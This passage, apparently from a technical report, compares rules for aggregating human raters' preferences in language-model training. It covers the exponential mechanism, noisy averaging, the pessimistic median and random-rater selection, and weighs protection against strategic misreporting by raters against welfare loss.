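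To see which case is more typical, the researchers estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. In all four datasets, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. The researchers described each option by 5 to 20 features, so they could not detect disagreement about anything those features left out.

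The developer also has to know who made each comparison. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pooled comparisons do not show how many people have each response as their favourite. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of half the group.

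Kim and colleagues design a rule that needs only pooled comparisons and limits how far a group can increase its influence by lying. A group that makes up a share w of raters can get its favourite response with a probability of at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. If both are one half, a group with a tenth of the raters can get its favourite response with a probability of at most 55 per cent. They note that the rule limits how over-represented a group can become, but does not limit an individual's incentive to lie.

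Following a random rater gives much stronger protection against large coalitions than the exponential mechanism does. If 100 of 1,000 raters coordinate their reports, they can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1 under the random-rater rule, but could change it by up to 0.987 under the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1.

### Which rule suits which raters

| Rule | Most one rater can gain | Welfare loss | Main requirements |
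|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism | about ε/4 | at most (2/(kε)) ln(N/β), plus 2f | a fixed list of policies and an estimate of each rater's utility for each policy |
| Noisy average of separate fits | τ, set by the noise | about 0.8√d/(kτ) from noise, plus errors in the fits and 2f | linear rewards |
| Any exactly strategyproof rule | 0 | at least (k − 1)/k of the best welfare, in the worst case | raters can rank responses in any order |
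| Pessimistic median | order κ√(d/m) | order √(d/k) + k√(d/m) | linear rewards, independent features, good coverage and roughly symmetric preferences |
| Random rater | 0, or at most 1/k if comparisons are noisy | up to (k − 1)/k of the best welfare, but small if raters largely agree | a record of who made each comparison |

With thousands of raters, the private rules offer the best combination of a small gain and a small loss. If each rater makes only a few comparisons, the exponential mechanism is safer than the noisy average, because the developer can keep the list of policies short and ask raters about those policies directly. Estimating a weight for every feature, as the noisy average requires, takes many more answers per person. Even with a short list, errors in the same direction across many raters will not average out. If each rater makes many comparisons, the noisy average lets the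 developer consider any policy instead of a fixed list.

With ten expert raters, differential privacy is of little use. At τ = 0.05 and with 100 policies, the exponential mechanism's loss bound is above 7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median rule is more promising if each expert makes thousands of comparisons, because its limit on the gain from lying depends on the number of comparisons per rater, m, and not on the number of raters, k. However, its welfare bound is useful only if there are far fewer features than raters.

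If ten experts each make only a few comparisons, none of these rules guarantees both honesty and high welfare. A random draw is reasonable if the experts mostly agree, and a majority vote is reasonable if there are only two policies. Otherwise, the developer could use the exponential mechanism with a large ε and rely on Huang and Kannan's charges to keep the experts honest. At ε = 10, the loss bound with ten experts and 100 policies is about 0.15. Calculating the charges might then take ten extra training runs instead of a thousand.
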